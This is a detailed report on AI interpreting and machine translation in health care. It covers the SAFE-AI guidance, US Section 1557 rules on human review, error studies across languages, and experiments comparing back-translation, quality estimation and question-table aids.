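Responsibility for a mistake is harder to assign with an app than with a human interpreter. A patient can complain about a certified interpreter, who may then face discipline. With an app, the fault might lie with the developer, the hospital that bought it or the doctor who used it for the wrong conversation. One advantage of software is that it can keep a complete record. Haynes describes a company called Lexi that transcribes every conversation and has clinicians and certified interpreters conduct regular audits. Such audits could find errors that nobody noticed at the time, which is rarely possible after an ordinary interpreted visit, but they help the patient only if they happen soon enough and someone contacts the patient. Recording also creates a privacy risk, since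 a conversation about an illness may end up on an outside company's servers.

Some of the duties matter less for software. It does not tire after 45 minutes, and it has no cousin in the waiting room.

### The SAFE-AI guidance and toolkit

The SAFE-AI Task Force (2024), a group of interpreting industry stakeholders with more than 50 active members, published guidance on AI interpreting in June 2024. The guidance has five main principles: autonomy for the people who use interpreting, their safety and wellbeing, transparency, human oversight, and privacy and security. The task force based it partly on a survey of people who use, request and provide interpreting.

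The principles are so broad that a hospital could claim to provide human oversight by having an interpreter listen to every conversation, or by checking a handful of transcripts each month. SAFE-AI Task Force slides from 2024 go a little further and call for clear protocols for supervision and defined responsibility for decisions made with AI.

Deaf people and sign language interpreters contributed substantially to the work. RID and the Conference of Interpreter Trainers led an advisory group of nearly 50 members, which carried out its own study of whether society and the technology were ready for automatic interpreting. The SAFE-AI Task Force's *Sign Language Interpreting Leaders Chart a Path for Ethical AI* presents the group's criteria as a basis for safety and fairness in all languages, spoken and signed. Under the slogan #DeafSafeAI, the group asks for systems that are safe, accountable,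 fair and ethical by design. Fourteen of its members also helped review the final guidance.

The results for spoken languages give some support to their concern about fairness. Timothy Riker, a member of the advisory group, describes sign languages as "low-resource", meaning that developers have little data to train on. Feinberg and colleagues give the same explanation for the poor results in languages such as Burmese. Average accuracy across all patients could therefore look good even if deaf signers received much worse service.

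In August 2025, the SAFE AI Task Force (2025) and the Coalition for Sign Language Equity in Technology (CoSET) released the first part of an evaluation toolkit for organisations. CoSET, an independent partner to the task force, sets standards for AI and sign language. MultiLingual's *SAFE AI Task Force and CoSET Release "AI Interpreting Solutions Evaluation Toolkit"* lists five sets of checklists. One scores each planned use by risk and defines when a human should take over. Another covers vendor contracts, including mandatory pilots and human backup.

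The toolkit is more practical than the guidance because a hospital can refuse to buy a system without human backup. But according to the announcement, performance measures and minimum expectations for the models come in a second part. A hospital with only the first part would still have to decide for itself how many errors to accept.

### Handing over to a human

Singh and colleagues propose that AI handle routine talk and that a certified interpreter take over when there is a high-stakes decision, an emotional conversation, low confidence in the AI output, an ambiguous term or a user's request. The interpreter could also watch the exchange and correct it. They have not tested the proposal. Some vendors already offer similar arrangements. Opalite sorts content by risk and automatically flags medium- and high-risk material for human review, according to Haynes, and staff can correct translations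 during the conversation.

Some triggers are easy to apply, such as a hospital rule that a person will interpret every discussion of consent to surgery. Danger is harder to spot in a conversation that starts as routine. Lopez Vera imagines a patient who uses an idiom for chest tightness, which the software renders as "discomfort" instead of "pressure". The doctor sees no emergency and does not call an interpreter. A program that looks for alarming words in the English text would miss the danger too, because the translation has removed the alarming word. Low confidence is also an unreliable signal, because the system might well have high confidence in a translation that misses a "not" in an otherwise ordinary sentence.

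Patients could ask for a human interpreter themselves, if the system lets them. The "user's request" in Singh and colleagues' proposal could presumably come from either the doctor or the patient. Letting patients ask would fit Mass General Brigham's finding that trust, autonomy and a sense of control shape their preferences. But a patient who asks aloud has to rely on the same app that may be misinterpreting them. A button labelled in the patient's language would avoid that, if someone explains it at the start. Even then, patients would mostly press it when they felt confused or uncomfortable, so they would be unlikely to press it after an instruction that was clear but wrong.

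The cost of human oversight depends on how much the interpreter does. Singh and colleagues estimate that a ten-minute conversation costs $0.03–$0.04 with LingualAI and $6.90–$10.60 with a human interpreter by phone or video. If one conversation in ten went to a human interpreter from the start, the average cost would be about $0.70 to $1.10. Having an interpreter listen to every conversation would cost about as much as having one do all the interpreting. An interpreter who monitored several conversations at once would cost less per conversation but would miss some errors.

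A handover also requires an available interpreter. Contra Costa Health, a county health system near San Francisco, has 11 full-time interpreters for its hospitals, clinics and detention facilities. Its patients speak more than a dozen languages, including rare ones such as Khmu, and nights are especially hard to cover. Staff told Haynes that some emergency and maternity patients spoke languages that even their outside phone service could not cover.

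Contra Costa is piloting AI to draft written translations, not for live interpreting. County policy requires a human to be involved in all direct communication with patients, though clinicians have limited discretion to make exceptions in an emergency when no interpreter is available, for example to share lab results. The pilot therefore provides little evidence about how well a live handover from AI to a human interpreter works, but the county's staffing problems show why one could fail. If a hospital is using AI because it could not find an interpreter, it will still lack one when the AI gives a low-confidence warning.

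### When the alternative is no interpreter

The best argument for live AI interpreting is that many patients would otherwise have no professional interpreter. In most of the emergency visits that Flores and colleagues recorded, families and staff managed without one and made many mistakes. An app that conveys most Spanish sentences correctly could do a lot of good there, especially when a doctor needs to know at three in the morning whether a patient is allergic to penicillin. It could also save time. In the study by Anisman and colleagues, mock Spanish visits took 5.6 minutes with AirPods and 8.3 minutes with an interpreter in the room.

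Lopez Vera accepts that AI may help when no interpreter is available, but objects to making it a routine replacement because that would create a lower standard of care for people who do not speak English. Whether an interpreter is available depends partly on what the hospital is willing to pay for. Once an app costs a few cents, a manager may find it harder to justify an interpreter on the night shift, and the app could therefore make interpreters less available. Jeffrey Miller, the director of health equity at a Californian health plan, told Haynes that quality would suffer if cost and speed became the focus.

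The argument for AI is also weaker for rare languages, where interpreters are hardest to find. Google Translate made most of its errors in the less common languages, and some newer medical systems do not cover many languages. Jaide, one of the start-ups in Haynes's survey, supports about 30 spoken languages, while the interpreting company LanguageLine advertises more than 240.

None of the three accuracy studies compared AI with a relative, a bilingual nurse or a doctor's school Spanish, which are the realistic alternatives in many emergencies. Until a study makes that comparison, it seems reasonable to use an app when waiting would be dangerous, while still trying to reach an interpreter. When the interpreter arrives, they should go over the allergies, doses and instructions again with the patient, because any errors in the earlier conversation may not have been corrected.

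## Human review of machine translation under US health care rules

Unlike a live conversation, a written translation can be held until someone has checked it. US health care rules require that check when a mistake in a machine translation could matter. About 28.5 million people in the US have limited English proficiency, according to *Overview of Health Coverage and Care for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026), a briefing from the health policy research group KFF.

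### What the rule requires

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform law, bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The ban covers national origin, which can include a person's language. Youdelman and de Kervor (2025) explain in *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557* that the ban applies to virtually every organisation in the health care system, including hospitals, clinics and insurers.

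The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) set out the details in a regulation, 45 CFR 92.201, which the government publishes online in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*. Under paragraph (c)(3), a qualified human translator must review a machine translation if any of these applies:

- The text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care.
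- Accuracy is essential.
- The original contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

A consent form for surgery meets all three conditions. A notice that the clinic's car park has moved probably meets none.

HHS's guidance letter *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024) quotes the definition of a qualified translator. Translators must have demonstrated that they can write and understand both English and the other language. They must translate accurately and impartially, using any specialised vocabulary the text needs, without changing, omitting or adding anything, and must follow their profession's ethical principles, including confidentiality. The definition names no particular exam, but the letter warns hospitals that a bilingual employee's own assurance is not enough.

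The law therefore relies on a separate reviewer who can read both texts to check the translation, rather than on the patient or the doctor. The letter describes machine translation as text-based, although Youdelman and de Kervor take it to include speech. The regulation separately requires hospitals to offer a qualified interpreter for spoken conversations.

### From 2016 to 2026

When HHS wrote the first version of the rule, some commenters wanted a ban on automated translation because it was inaccurate for medical vocabulary, according to Slator (2016), a news site for the language industry. HHS refused, partly because a ban might "unintentionally stifle innovation". It said a hospital could rely on an automated translation of a document only if a qualified translator reviewed it and edited it as needed.

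A 2020 version of the rule covered fewer programmes and services, as the American Hospital Association (2022) noted when HHS proposed to reverse the change. That 2022 proposal already contained the three conditions, according to Slator's *New Proposed Rule to Section 1557 May Expand Language Access*. HHS published the final rule in May 2024, and it took effect that July. As written, it is less strict than the 2016 explanation, because some machine translations no longer need a reviewer.

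The review requirement appears to still be in force in late 2026. A federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule in October 2025, but only where they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS confirmed in a Federal Register notice (2026) that the other provisions remain in force. HHS has since listed a new Section 1557 proposal on its regulatory agenda. The Center for Reproductive Rights expects the proposal to deal with sex discrimination (*Trump administration releases the long overdue 2026 Unified Agenda*, 2026), but HHS had not published the text when the agenda came out in July.

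The requirement has not changed, but enforcement may be weakening. In July 2026, HHS ended liability for unintentional discrimination under its Title VI regulations, which implement an older civil rights law that also protects people who speak little English. Patients therefore have one less ground for complaint. LeadingAge (2026), an association of non-profit care providers, notes that the change applies only to Title VI and so does not affect the translation rule.

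### One discharge sheet

Suppose a children's hospital is sending home a boy with asthma whose parents read Vietnamese. His doctor writes a sheet in English with a "yellow zone" section, which tells him to take his rescue medicine and regular medicines when he feels unwell. A nurse pastes the text into translation software. The Vietnamese version mentions feeling unwell but leaves out the medicines. Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025) list this omission among their examples of errors that could harm a patient in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*.

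Someone then has to decide whether the sheet needs review. They don't need to know Vietnamese to do this, because the conditions concern the importance and difficulty of the original text. The sheet clearly meets them, so a translator compares the two versions, restores the missing instruction and releases the sheet. The hospital must also attach a notice, in English and at least 15 other languages common in the state, that free language help is available.

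The first risk is that the nurse classifies the sheet as general educational material, in which case nobody reviews it. Deeana Jang, a civil rights lawyer, told Haynes that federal rules do not clearly define "critical", which leaves each health system to set its own definition. Haynes lists pre-visit instructions and post-discharge notes among the "low-risk" texts for which hospitals are trying AI. Yet pre-visit instructions may tell a patient to stop eating before an anaesthetic, and a mistake there could be dangerous.

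The family may also leave before the review. A nurse might print the draft because the family's ride is waiting, or an online patient portal might release it automatically. The hospital then has to get the correction to them and make sure they throw away the first version.

A hurried translator might read only the Vietnamese, notice that it flows well and approve it. The omission shows only when the Vietnamese is compared with the English. In a review of recent research, *Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare*, Briva-Iglesias (2026) lists omissions and mistranslations hidden by fluent wording among the main dangers of these tools.

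Finally, the hospital may have no record of the review. If the boy returns to the emergency department, his doctors may want to know who approved the sheet and which version the family received. The regulation requires documentation when a patient asks a relative to interpret, but its paragraph on machine translation does not mention it. According to Haynes, most hospitals that use the translation start-up Jaide Health still copy and paste text between systems, and the need for audit trails is one of the obstacles to connecting them properly. A clinician at a Californian clinic network told Haynes, "If you sign it, it's your responsibility." That is reasonable for the English sheet, but the family learns nothing about the Vietnamese from the signature. A log of the machine's draft, the edited version and the reviewer's name would be more useful.

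### Where Children's Hospital Los Angeles draws the line

Haynes presents Children's Hospital Los Angeles as a case study in defining "critical" and "non-critical" translation. The hospital's interpreters review every AI draft of a discharge summary before releasing it. Haynes does not give a test for sorting other kinds of text, or say which ones the hospital would send without review.

Treating every discharge summary as critical saves staff from having to judge each one at the end of a shift, but it also means spending time on summaries that have nothing wrong with them.

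About 70% of the hospital's patients speak Spanish. Interpreters used to spend up to two hours translating the papers for one discharge, which limited them to roughly four discharges a day. They now paste the English into Jaide's software and correct its draft, which takes 5–10 minutes. The hospital started with summaries of outpatient visits and later added inpatient discharges.

Whether 5–10 minutes is enough depends on the length of the sheet. The sheets that Martos and colleagues studied at another children's hospital had a median of 243 words, short enough to compare carefully with a translation in that time. The longest had 1,177 words. At 240 words a minute, a reviewer would need about ten minutes just to read it and a translation of similar length.

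### Errors in four languages

Martos and colleagues took 34 discharge sheets that Seattle Children's Hospital issued in 2023 and 2024 and divided them into 148 sections. Professional translators and Microsoft's Azure AI Translator each translated every sheet into Spanish, Simplified Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali. Other professional translators then scored each section from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) without being told whether a person or the software had translated it. The same person scored both versions of a sheet.

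| Mean score, AI / professional | Fluency | Adequacy | Meaning | Error severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 3.82 / 4.20 | 4.61 / 4.70 | 4.46 / 4.54 | 4.66 / 4.69 |
| Vietnamese | 3.01 / 3.70 | 3.82 / 4.36 | 3.45 / 4.03 | 3.59 / 4.42 |
| Simplified Chinese | 3.02 / 3.91 | 4.23 / 4.72 | 3.31 / 4.26 | 3.45 / 4.35 |
| Somali | 2.08 / 3.79 | 2.59 / 4.45 | 2.31 / 4.28 | 2.43 / 4.47 |

Adequacy covers accuracy, completeness and suitability for the context. A severity score of 3 or below meant that an error could delay or impair care, or harm the patient. The next table shows the number of these serious errors.

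| Share with a serious error | Sections, AI | Sections, professional | Whole sheets, AI | Whole sheets, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

In Spanish, the AI's translations were clearly worse than the professionals' only in fluency. Serious errors affected eight of the AI's sheets and four of the professionals', but 34 sheets are too few to show whether that difference is real. In the other three languages, the AI was worse on every measure. The raters may sometimes have recognised the AI's style. Raters in one language may also have been stricter than those in another, so comparisons within a language are more reliable than comparisons between languages.

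Current software probably makes fewer of these errors. The Seattle hospital chose a conventional translation system over a large language model, partly because it feared hallucinations (fluent output with no basis in the source). *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* found no harmful errors in ChatGPT-4's Albanian, Portuguese or Vietnamese translations, but still concluded that human oversight was necessary.

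Language models' accuracy also varies by language. *Beyond translation* describes a 2025 study by Kong and colleagues in which ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate got more than 90% of sentences right in Spanish and Chinese. In Russian, the figures were about 89% for ChatGPT-4 and 80% for Google Translate, and up to 6% of the instruction sets contained potentially harmful errors.

The rule requires the same review in every language, but the reviewer's job is much harder in some languages than in others. To match the professional translators' error rate in the Seattle study, reviewers who added no errors of their own would have to fix about 62% of the faulty Chinese sections, 67% of the Vietnamese and 86% of the Somali. A Somali reviewer who fixed 80% of the faulty sections would leave serious errors in about 18% of all sections, compared with 13% when a professional translated from scratch. With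 software that weak, a hospital would do better to have the translator start from the English.

In Spanish, the software and the professionals made serious errors in the same share of sections, yet the rule requires a second reader only for the software. This could justify either dropping the review in Spanish or checking the professionals' work too. Checking the professionals seems at least as reasonable, since about one in eight of their Spanish sheets had serious errors.

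### What reviewers catch

The best evidence for review comes from studies of post-editing, in which a translator corrects a machine's draft. Briva-Iglesias cites a 2025 study by Brewster and colleagues in which post-edited translations were at least as good as professional translations and much faster to produce. This supports the workflow in Los Angeles.

Briva-Iglesias does not report how many errors reviewers miss. The quality of the final versions does not show this, because a good draft will still look good after a careless review. Measuring it directly would require planting known errors in drafts and counting how many survive the review.

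Jaide's own evaluation in Los Angeles doesn't settle the matter either. The company used feedback from the hospital's interpreters and found that more than 99% of Spanish discharge summaries were "medically acceptable" and that most edits were stylistic. In Seattle, the raters found serious errors in 12% of the Spanish sheets that professionals had translated. Jaide's software may be very good, but the Los Angeles test was probably more lenient than the one in Seattle. The interpreters may also have missed some errors, and translations with those errors would have counted as successes.

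Good drafts may make reviewers less careful. At the Seattle error rate, someone reviewing Spanish translations would read about 14 sound sections for every one with a serious error, and could easily start to skim. A hospital could check for this by having a second translator recheck a random sample of approved sheets.

### When the patient is ready to leave

The strongest objection to review is that patients need their instructions when they go home. The regulation requires language help to be timely as well as accurate. According to Martos and colleagues, hospitals can sometimes get a professional translation within 90–120 minutes, but it more often takes several days. A parent who can't read the English sheet may give the wrong dose in the meantime. An unreviewed Spanish translation would often be better than nothing, since 26 of the 34 in Seattle had no serious error. However, only one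 of the Somali translations had no serious error.

Machine drafts can shorten the wait for a translation to minutes if a reviewer is on duty. At night, or when the patient speaks a rare language, the hospital may have to choose between providing an unreviewed translated sheet and providing none.

The guidance letter allows review to come later in urgent circumstances, such as when an emergency medical technician uses machine translation while someone looks for an interpreter. A qualified translator must then check the translation "as soon as practicable". An ordinary evening discharge does not obviously count as urgent. The letter contains nothing about telling the patient of any errors the translator finds. By contrast, when a relative interprets in an emergency, the regulation requires the qualified interpreter who arrives later to confirm or supplement what the relative said. A hospital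 that hands out unreviewed translated instructions should likewise take the patient's phone number and call, through an interpreter, if a correction changes the instructions.

It is safer to have an interpreter go through the English sheet aloud with the family before they leave, by phone if necessary, and send the reviewed translation later. The family has to remember the conversation until the translation arrives, but they do not risk taking home a mistranslated sheet.

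Warning labels cost less than human review. HHS says hospitals should warn patients that a machine translation may contain errors, but only when the translation does not need review, so a hospital can't use the warning to avoid reviewing a critical document. The warning is a crude way to show confidence, because it would be the same on a Spanish sheet with no serious errors and a Somali sheet full of them, and it does not show which sentence is wrong. It would help more if it also told patients, in their own language, how to reach someone who can explain the sheet.

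Hospitals can also have much of the text translated in advance. Of the 34 Seattle sheets, 27 consisted entirely of template text. A hospital could have its templates professionally translated once and reuse them, leaving translators free to work on what doctors write for individual patients. At the prices Haynes reports, $0.10 to $0.30 a word, translating a 243-word template would cost about $24 to $73 per language. The hospital would need a new translation whenever it changed the English, and a translator would still have to handle any doses or dates a doctor added.

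## Deciding whether to send a translation one cannot read

Many translations never reach a bilingual reviewer. A hospital may have none on duty, and no health care rule covers a landlord's notice or a message to a neighbour. The sender must then decide alone whether to send a text they cannot read, though several kinds of software can help them judge it.

Ki and colleagues, whose study of COVID-19 guidance appeared at the start, compared four aids for deciding whether to send a translation one cannot read: error highlights, a written AI assessment, back-translation and a table of questions. None of them meets the US requirement that a qualified translator review critical health texts.

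### One dosage sentence and four aids

Suppose a doctor writes "Take one tablet every other day with food", and translation software produces "Tome una tableta todos los días con comida". The Spanish is fluent, but it tells the patient to take a tablet every day, which doubles the dose.

Error highlights come from *quality estimation*, software that predicts how good a translation is without a correct version to compare it with. Developers train it on translations that people have rated. Some versions give the whole sentence one score, and others mark the words that are probably wrong. Here the software might colour "todos los días" red. The doctor would know where the problem was, but not whether it was a dangerous mistake or a slightly odd phrase.

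In a written assessment, a language model reads both texts and comments on the translation in a few sentences. It might explain that "todos los días" means "every day" and that this changes the dose, which is all the doctor needs to know. But it might instead call the translation clear and accurate, and the doctor can't check that comment any better than they can check the Spanish.

*Back-translation* turns the Spanish back into English: "Take one tablet every day with food." The doctor can compare two English sentences. The only difference is the missing word "other", which a hurried reader could easily overlook.

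A question table splits the comparison between the original and its back-translation into smaller ones. In the method from *AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025), a language model lists the facts in the original, and a second program discards any that the original does not support. Another model writes questions about the remaining facts and answers each question twice, once from the original and once from the back-translation.

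| Question | Answer from the original | Answer from the back-translation |
|---|---|---|
| How many tablets should the patient take? | One | One |
| How often? | Every other day | Every day |
| With what? | Food | Food |

The method can also reduce the table to a score, the average similarity of the paired answers:

score = (1/N) Σ D(aᵢ, bᵢ),

where N is the number of questions, aᵢ and bᵢ are the two answers to question i, and D measures how similar they are. One option for D is F1, which measures how many words the answers share. "Every other day" and "every day" have two words in common and get an F1 of 0.8, so the whole table scores 0.93. "One tablet" and "a single tablet" mean the same thing but get only 0.5, even if the software ignores the "a". On average the score does separate serious errors from trivial ones. In the tests in *AskQE*, it was 0.815 for translations with a spelling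 mistake and 0.496 for those with an altered meaning. For a single dosage sentence, though, the doctor is much better off reading the table than the score.

The table can miss material that the translation has added, because all its questions come from the original. If the Spanish also told the patient to stop taking other medicines, the back-translation would show the extra instruction, but the table might not.

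### How back-translation can hide or invent an error

Suppose the software leaves the English word "once" in a Spanish instruction to take a tablet once a day. A Spanish reader will read it as *once*, the Spanish word for eleven. Software translating the sentence back into English may leave "once" unchanged and produce "once a day", so the doctor sees a perfect match.

Literal translations can hide errors in the same way. Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, used a hospital instruction that prescribed a one-week "clonazepam bridge", a short course of an anti-seizure drug to cover a gap in treatment. Google Translate's Chinese version appears to have used the ordinary word for a bridge, which would baffle a patient but would probably translate back into English as "bridge".

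Back-translation can also make a good translation look bad. In the same study, "You were in the hospital because you had a loss of consciousness" came back as "You are in the hospital because you lose consciousness". Chinese verbs do not mark tense, so the software had to supply one when translating back into English. A doctor might wrongly conclude that the Chinese described a patient who keeps fainting.

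*AskQE* argues that a good translation system is unlikely to mask errors when translating back, and that at worst it will add errors and make the sender too cautious. This is convincing when the translation has lost information. Nothing in "todos los días" would make software restore the word "other". The argument is less convincing for stray English words and literal idioms, which mislead a human reader but still contain enough for software to recover the original. Using a different system to translate back would not necessarily help, since most systems would translate the Chinese word for a bridge as "bridge".

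### Studies from 2020 to 2023

Early results were mixed. In *Outbound Translation User Interface Ptakopět* (2020), Zouhar and Bojar asked Czech speakers to write questions in German, which they did not speak. They concluded that back-translation worked very well for users, at least with mid-quality translation systems.

In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (Zouhar, Novák and colleagues, 2021), people wrote in English for translation into Czech and Estonian. Back-translation made the writers more confident in the translations but did not improve their objective quality. One possible reason is that a writer who rephrases until the back-translation looks right is selecting for a good back-translation, which is not quite the same as a good translation.

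This result is about composing a message, but a doctor with a finished text only has to decide whether to hand it over. Mehandru and colleagues studied that decision with 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. The researchers took 28 sentences from real emergency department discharge instructions, choosing some for their complexity or for words with several meanings, and ran them through Google Translate. Three bilingual physicians judged whether each translation was adequate and how much harm it could do.

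The participants first decided without help whether they would give each translation to a patient. They then went through the same sentences again with one aid. Thirty-five participants saw a back-translation, and the other 30 saw a quality estimation label that rated the meaning as consistent with the original, mostly retained, or only partly preserved.

The next table shows how many physicians in each group made the right decision on seven of the sentences.

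| Instruction | Risk from the translation | With back-translation | With quality estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resume two seizure drugs, plus a week of clonazepam | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Start two antibiotics at stated doses | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons drained your knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drink fluids to stay hydrated | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| A vasovagal response probably made you faint | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
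| Do not drink or drive after taking Norco, a painkiller | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
| Avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

Both groups did badly on the last sentence. The results include only the share of correct decisions, so they don't show whether most physicians sent a bad translation or withheld a good one.

The labels explain much of the gap on the more dangerous sentences. Of the nine translations that carried a moderate or greater risk, the software gave only two its strongest warning and rated two others as fully consistent. Both high-risk translations, including the one with the antibiotic doses, got the middle label. A physician told that a translation keeps "most of the meaning" still can't tell whether the missing part is the dose.

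Quality estimation did better on translations that were fine. To compare the aids overall, Mehandru and colleagues used *confidence-weighted accuracy*, which Ki and colleagues later adopted:

CWA = (1/n) Σ sᵢ × cᵢ/5,

where n is the number of decisions, sᵢ is +1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, and cᵢ is the person's confidence from 1 to 5. Suppose a doctor makes two right decisions with confidence 5 and 3, and two wrong ones with confidence 2 and 5. The score is (1 + 0.6 − 0.4 − 1)/4 = 0.05. If the doctor had rated the last decision 1 instead of 5, it would be 0.25, although half the decisions would still be wrong.

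The physicians' confidence-weighted accuracy rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with quality estimation (presumably on a scale from −100 to 100) and hardly changed with back-translation, from 7.9 to 8.6. But this score is an imperfect measure of whether people can tell when they are right. Someone who is right 60% of the time scores 0.20 by always claiming full confidence and only 0.12 by always choosing a confidence of 3. The score also penalizes withholding a good sentence as heavily as giving the patient a dangerous one. For discharge instructions, the table above is more informative than the overall score.

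The physicians preferred quality estimation, although back-translation had exposed far more of the harmful errors. They rated their confidence in using quality estimation at work at 2.6 out of 5, compared with 1.6 for back-translation.

### Twenty translations for a neighbour

Ki and colleagues analysed answers from 72 English-speaking participants, after excluding one who failed the attention checks. Each participant saw 20 sentences with Spanish translations. For each one, they chose between "safe to share as-is" and "needs bilingual review before sharing", and rated their confidence. They then saw one of the four aids, which was the same for all 20 sentences, and answered again. Five bilingual annotators had decided the correct answers, and half of the translations were unsafe.

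| Aid | Accuracy before | Accuracy with aid | CWA before | CWA with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 0.593 | 0.647 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| AI assessment | 0.634 | 0.693 | 0.232 | 0.353 |
| Back-translation | 0.603 | 0.716 | 0.188 | 0.388 |
| Question table | 0.659 | 0.765 | 0.282 | 0.488 |

People with the question table scored highest, but they had also scored highest before they saw it. Their accuracy rose by 10.6 percentage points, slightly less than the 11.3 points for people with a back-translation, and the two groups' final scores did not differ significantly. Since the table is built from a back-translation, much of its benefit may come from the back-translation itself.

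The differences between groups are also less certain than the published significance tests suggest. The standard errors match those expected from 360 independent decisions per group, but only 18 people made those decisions, and some people are better at the task than others. In a rough recalculation by person, the question table still beats highlights, but its lead over the AI assessment could be due to chance.

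The study defines *over-reliance* as changing a right decision to a wrong one after seeing the aid, and *under-reliance* as sticking with a wrong decision. The next table lists both alongside the outcomes that matter to the neighbour, namely how many unsafe translations people would have shared and how many safe ones they would have held back.

| Aid | Changed from right to wrong | Stayed wrong | Unsafe translations accepted | Safe translations held back |
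|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | – | – | 49.1% | 26.7% |
| Error highlights | 10.0% | 25.6% | 45.4% | 24.7% |
| AI assessment | 13.3% | 18.1% | 31.9% | 29.1% |
| Back-translation | 7.2% | 21.1% | 37.8% | 19.5% |
| Question table | 7.8% | 15.3% | 31.3% | 15.2% |

The study's term "under-reliance" can be misleading. It includes cases where the highlighting software finds no errors in an unsafe translation and the participant continues to accept it, even though the participant has done what the software suggested.

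In the last two columns, people who read an AI assessment accepted hardly any more unsafe translations than people with the question table. They did worse overall because they held back almost twice as many safe ones, which might not matter much to a sender who can easily get a bilingual review. The assessment also led to the most changes from a right decision to a wrong one, yet participants rated it as helpful as back-translation and the question table (4.39 out of 5 for all three).

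### Why highlights on unreadable text fail

Highlights helped least, and the improvement in accuracy was not statistically significant. One participant complained that the aid "doesn't tell me what the highlighted translated words mean". Another thought it would help only people who already knew Spanish. Participants also rated highlights as the most mentally tiring aid.

A highlight shows readers where to look, so it is useful only if they can judge the text there. Viewers can read captions that have doubtful words marked in colour, but a sender who cannot read the translation can only count the marks and guess from their colours. The count is not very informative, since the software marked an average of 1.43 passages per sentence even though half the translations were safe to share.

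### Confirming good translations and catching bad ones

With every aid except the AI assessment, people were significantly better at recognising safe translations than unsafe ones. Even with the question table, they correctly judged 84.8% of the safe translations and 68.7% of the unsafe ones.

Part of the reason is that people were inclined to accept translations. Without an aid, they accepted 73% of the safe ones and 49% of the unsafe ones, or about 61% overall. This inclination helped them on the safe translations, where accepting was correct. The AI assessment more or less removed it, which explains why the group that received the assessment did about equally well on both kinds.

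Catching a bad translation is also harder. The aid has to reveal the error, and the sender has to notice it and realise that it matters. The tables had only 2.65 questions per sentence on average, so some may have had no question about the word that changed. In 44 of the 360 decisions with the question table, people accepted an unsafe translation both before and after seeing the table.

The correct answers were also less clear for the unsafe translations. All five bilingual annotators agreed on the safe ones, but on average only four agreed on each unsafe one. Some of the decisions counted as participants' mistakes were therefore ones that a bilingual person would also have made.

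### From the experiment to real messages

Ki and colleagues created the errors in their study by having a language model, GPT-4o, introduce mistakes into correct translations. Nine of the ten unsafe translations contained a serious mistake, such as an altered meaning or an omission. Google Translate then produced the back-translations. Because it hadn't made the errors, it was unlikely to undo them. In everyday use, people often translate in both directions with the same app, and the second translation may undo the first one's mistakes. The physicians' results are reassuring here, because Google Translate worked in both directions and made its own errors, and back-translation still exposed most of the dangerous ones. But that study covered only 28 sentences, some chosen because they were hard to translate.

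Both experiments also used languages that translation software handles fairly well. With a language such as Somali, back-translation would probably add many errors, and senders would have to hold back a large share of good translations. Spanish may also have given English speakers clues through similar words. Participants were right about 62% of the time before they had any aid, which is better than guessing.

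Length could matter too, because participants judged one sentence at a time, whereas the discharge sheets from Seattle had a median of 243 words. At 16 words a sentence, a sheet of that length would have about 15 sentences and require about 40 questions. Reading a whole back-translation would be quicker, but people may not notice what a long text has lost. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026), 306 people saw original texts beside two kinds of AI translation, one easier to read and the other more faithful. They rated the faithful version higher for simple stories, but their ratings did not reliably differ for complex literary and philosophical prose, even with the original in front of them.

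The experiment's even split between safe and unsafe translations makes the largest difference. According to a 2019 study that Mehandru and colleagues cite, Google Translate made potentially harmful errors when translating discharge instructions, in 2% of Spanish sentences and 8% of Chinese ones. If 20 of 1,000 translations were unsafe and senders did as well with the question table as they did in the experiment, they would hold back 163 translations, only 14 of them unsafe, and still send 6 unsafe ones.

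Holding back 163 of the 1,000 translations could be worthwhile if a bilingual person can review them, which is far less work than reviewing all 1,000. Without a reviewer, 149 people would miss out on a good translation. The senders' accuracy would be about 84%, compared with 98% for someone who sent everything without looking. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to an aid's value when errors are rare but dangerous.

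Unsafe translations may be rarer still with current software. In *HealMed* (2026), experts who revised machine-translated medical texts changed 4.8% of the words on average across eight languages, and 1.0% in Spanish. For *LiveClin* (2026), Chinese-speaking physicians compared translations by OpenAI's o3 model with professional ones and found them clinically equivalent 99.2% of the time. Both projects translated texts for testing medical AI, and these texts may be tidier than a doctor's hurried notes. When errors are this rare, senders may stop reading the aid carefully. The experiment could not test for that because half of its translations were unsafe.

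### What the recipient can do

All of these aids are for the sender. Ki and colleagues note that back-translation would not suit the recipient, who has only the translation. A patient who reads only Spanish gains nothing from an English back-translation. Highlights would be more useful to the patient than to the sender, because the patient can read the marked words. A language model could also write its assessment in Spanish.

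Recipients do poorly without any aid. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, asked 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington to help a fictional Spanish speaker find something she had lost. The visitors read her messages in Spanish with an English translation and chose which of two pictures showed the place she meant. One message said she had stepped on letters and signs, but the translation read "Write letters and signs of many languages", which pointed to the wrong picture.

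The 63 visitors who knew no Spanish did not notice errors of any kind. They missed even clumsy English, such as "bristle instrument" for a string instrument, which English speakers had detected in earlier checks of the material. Xiao and colleagues conclude that these visitors relied on the translations because they did not know what else to do, not because they were confident in them. The study did not test whether an aid would have helped.

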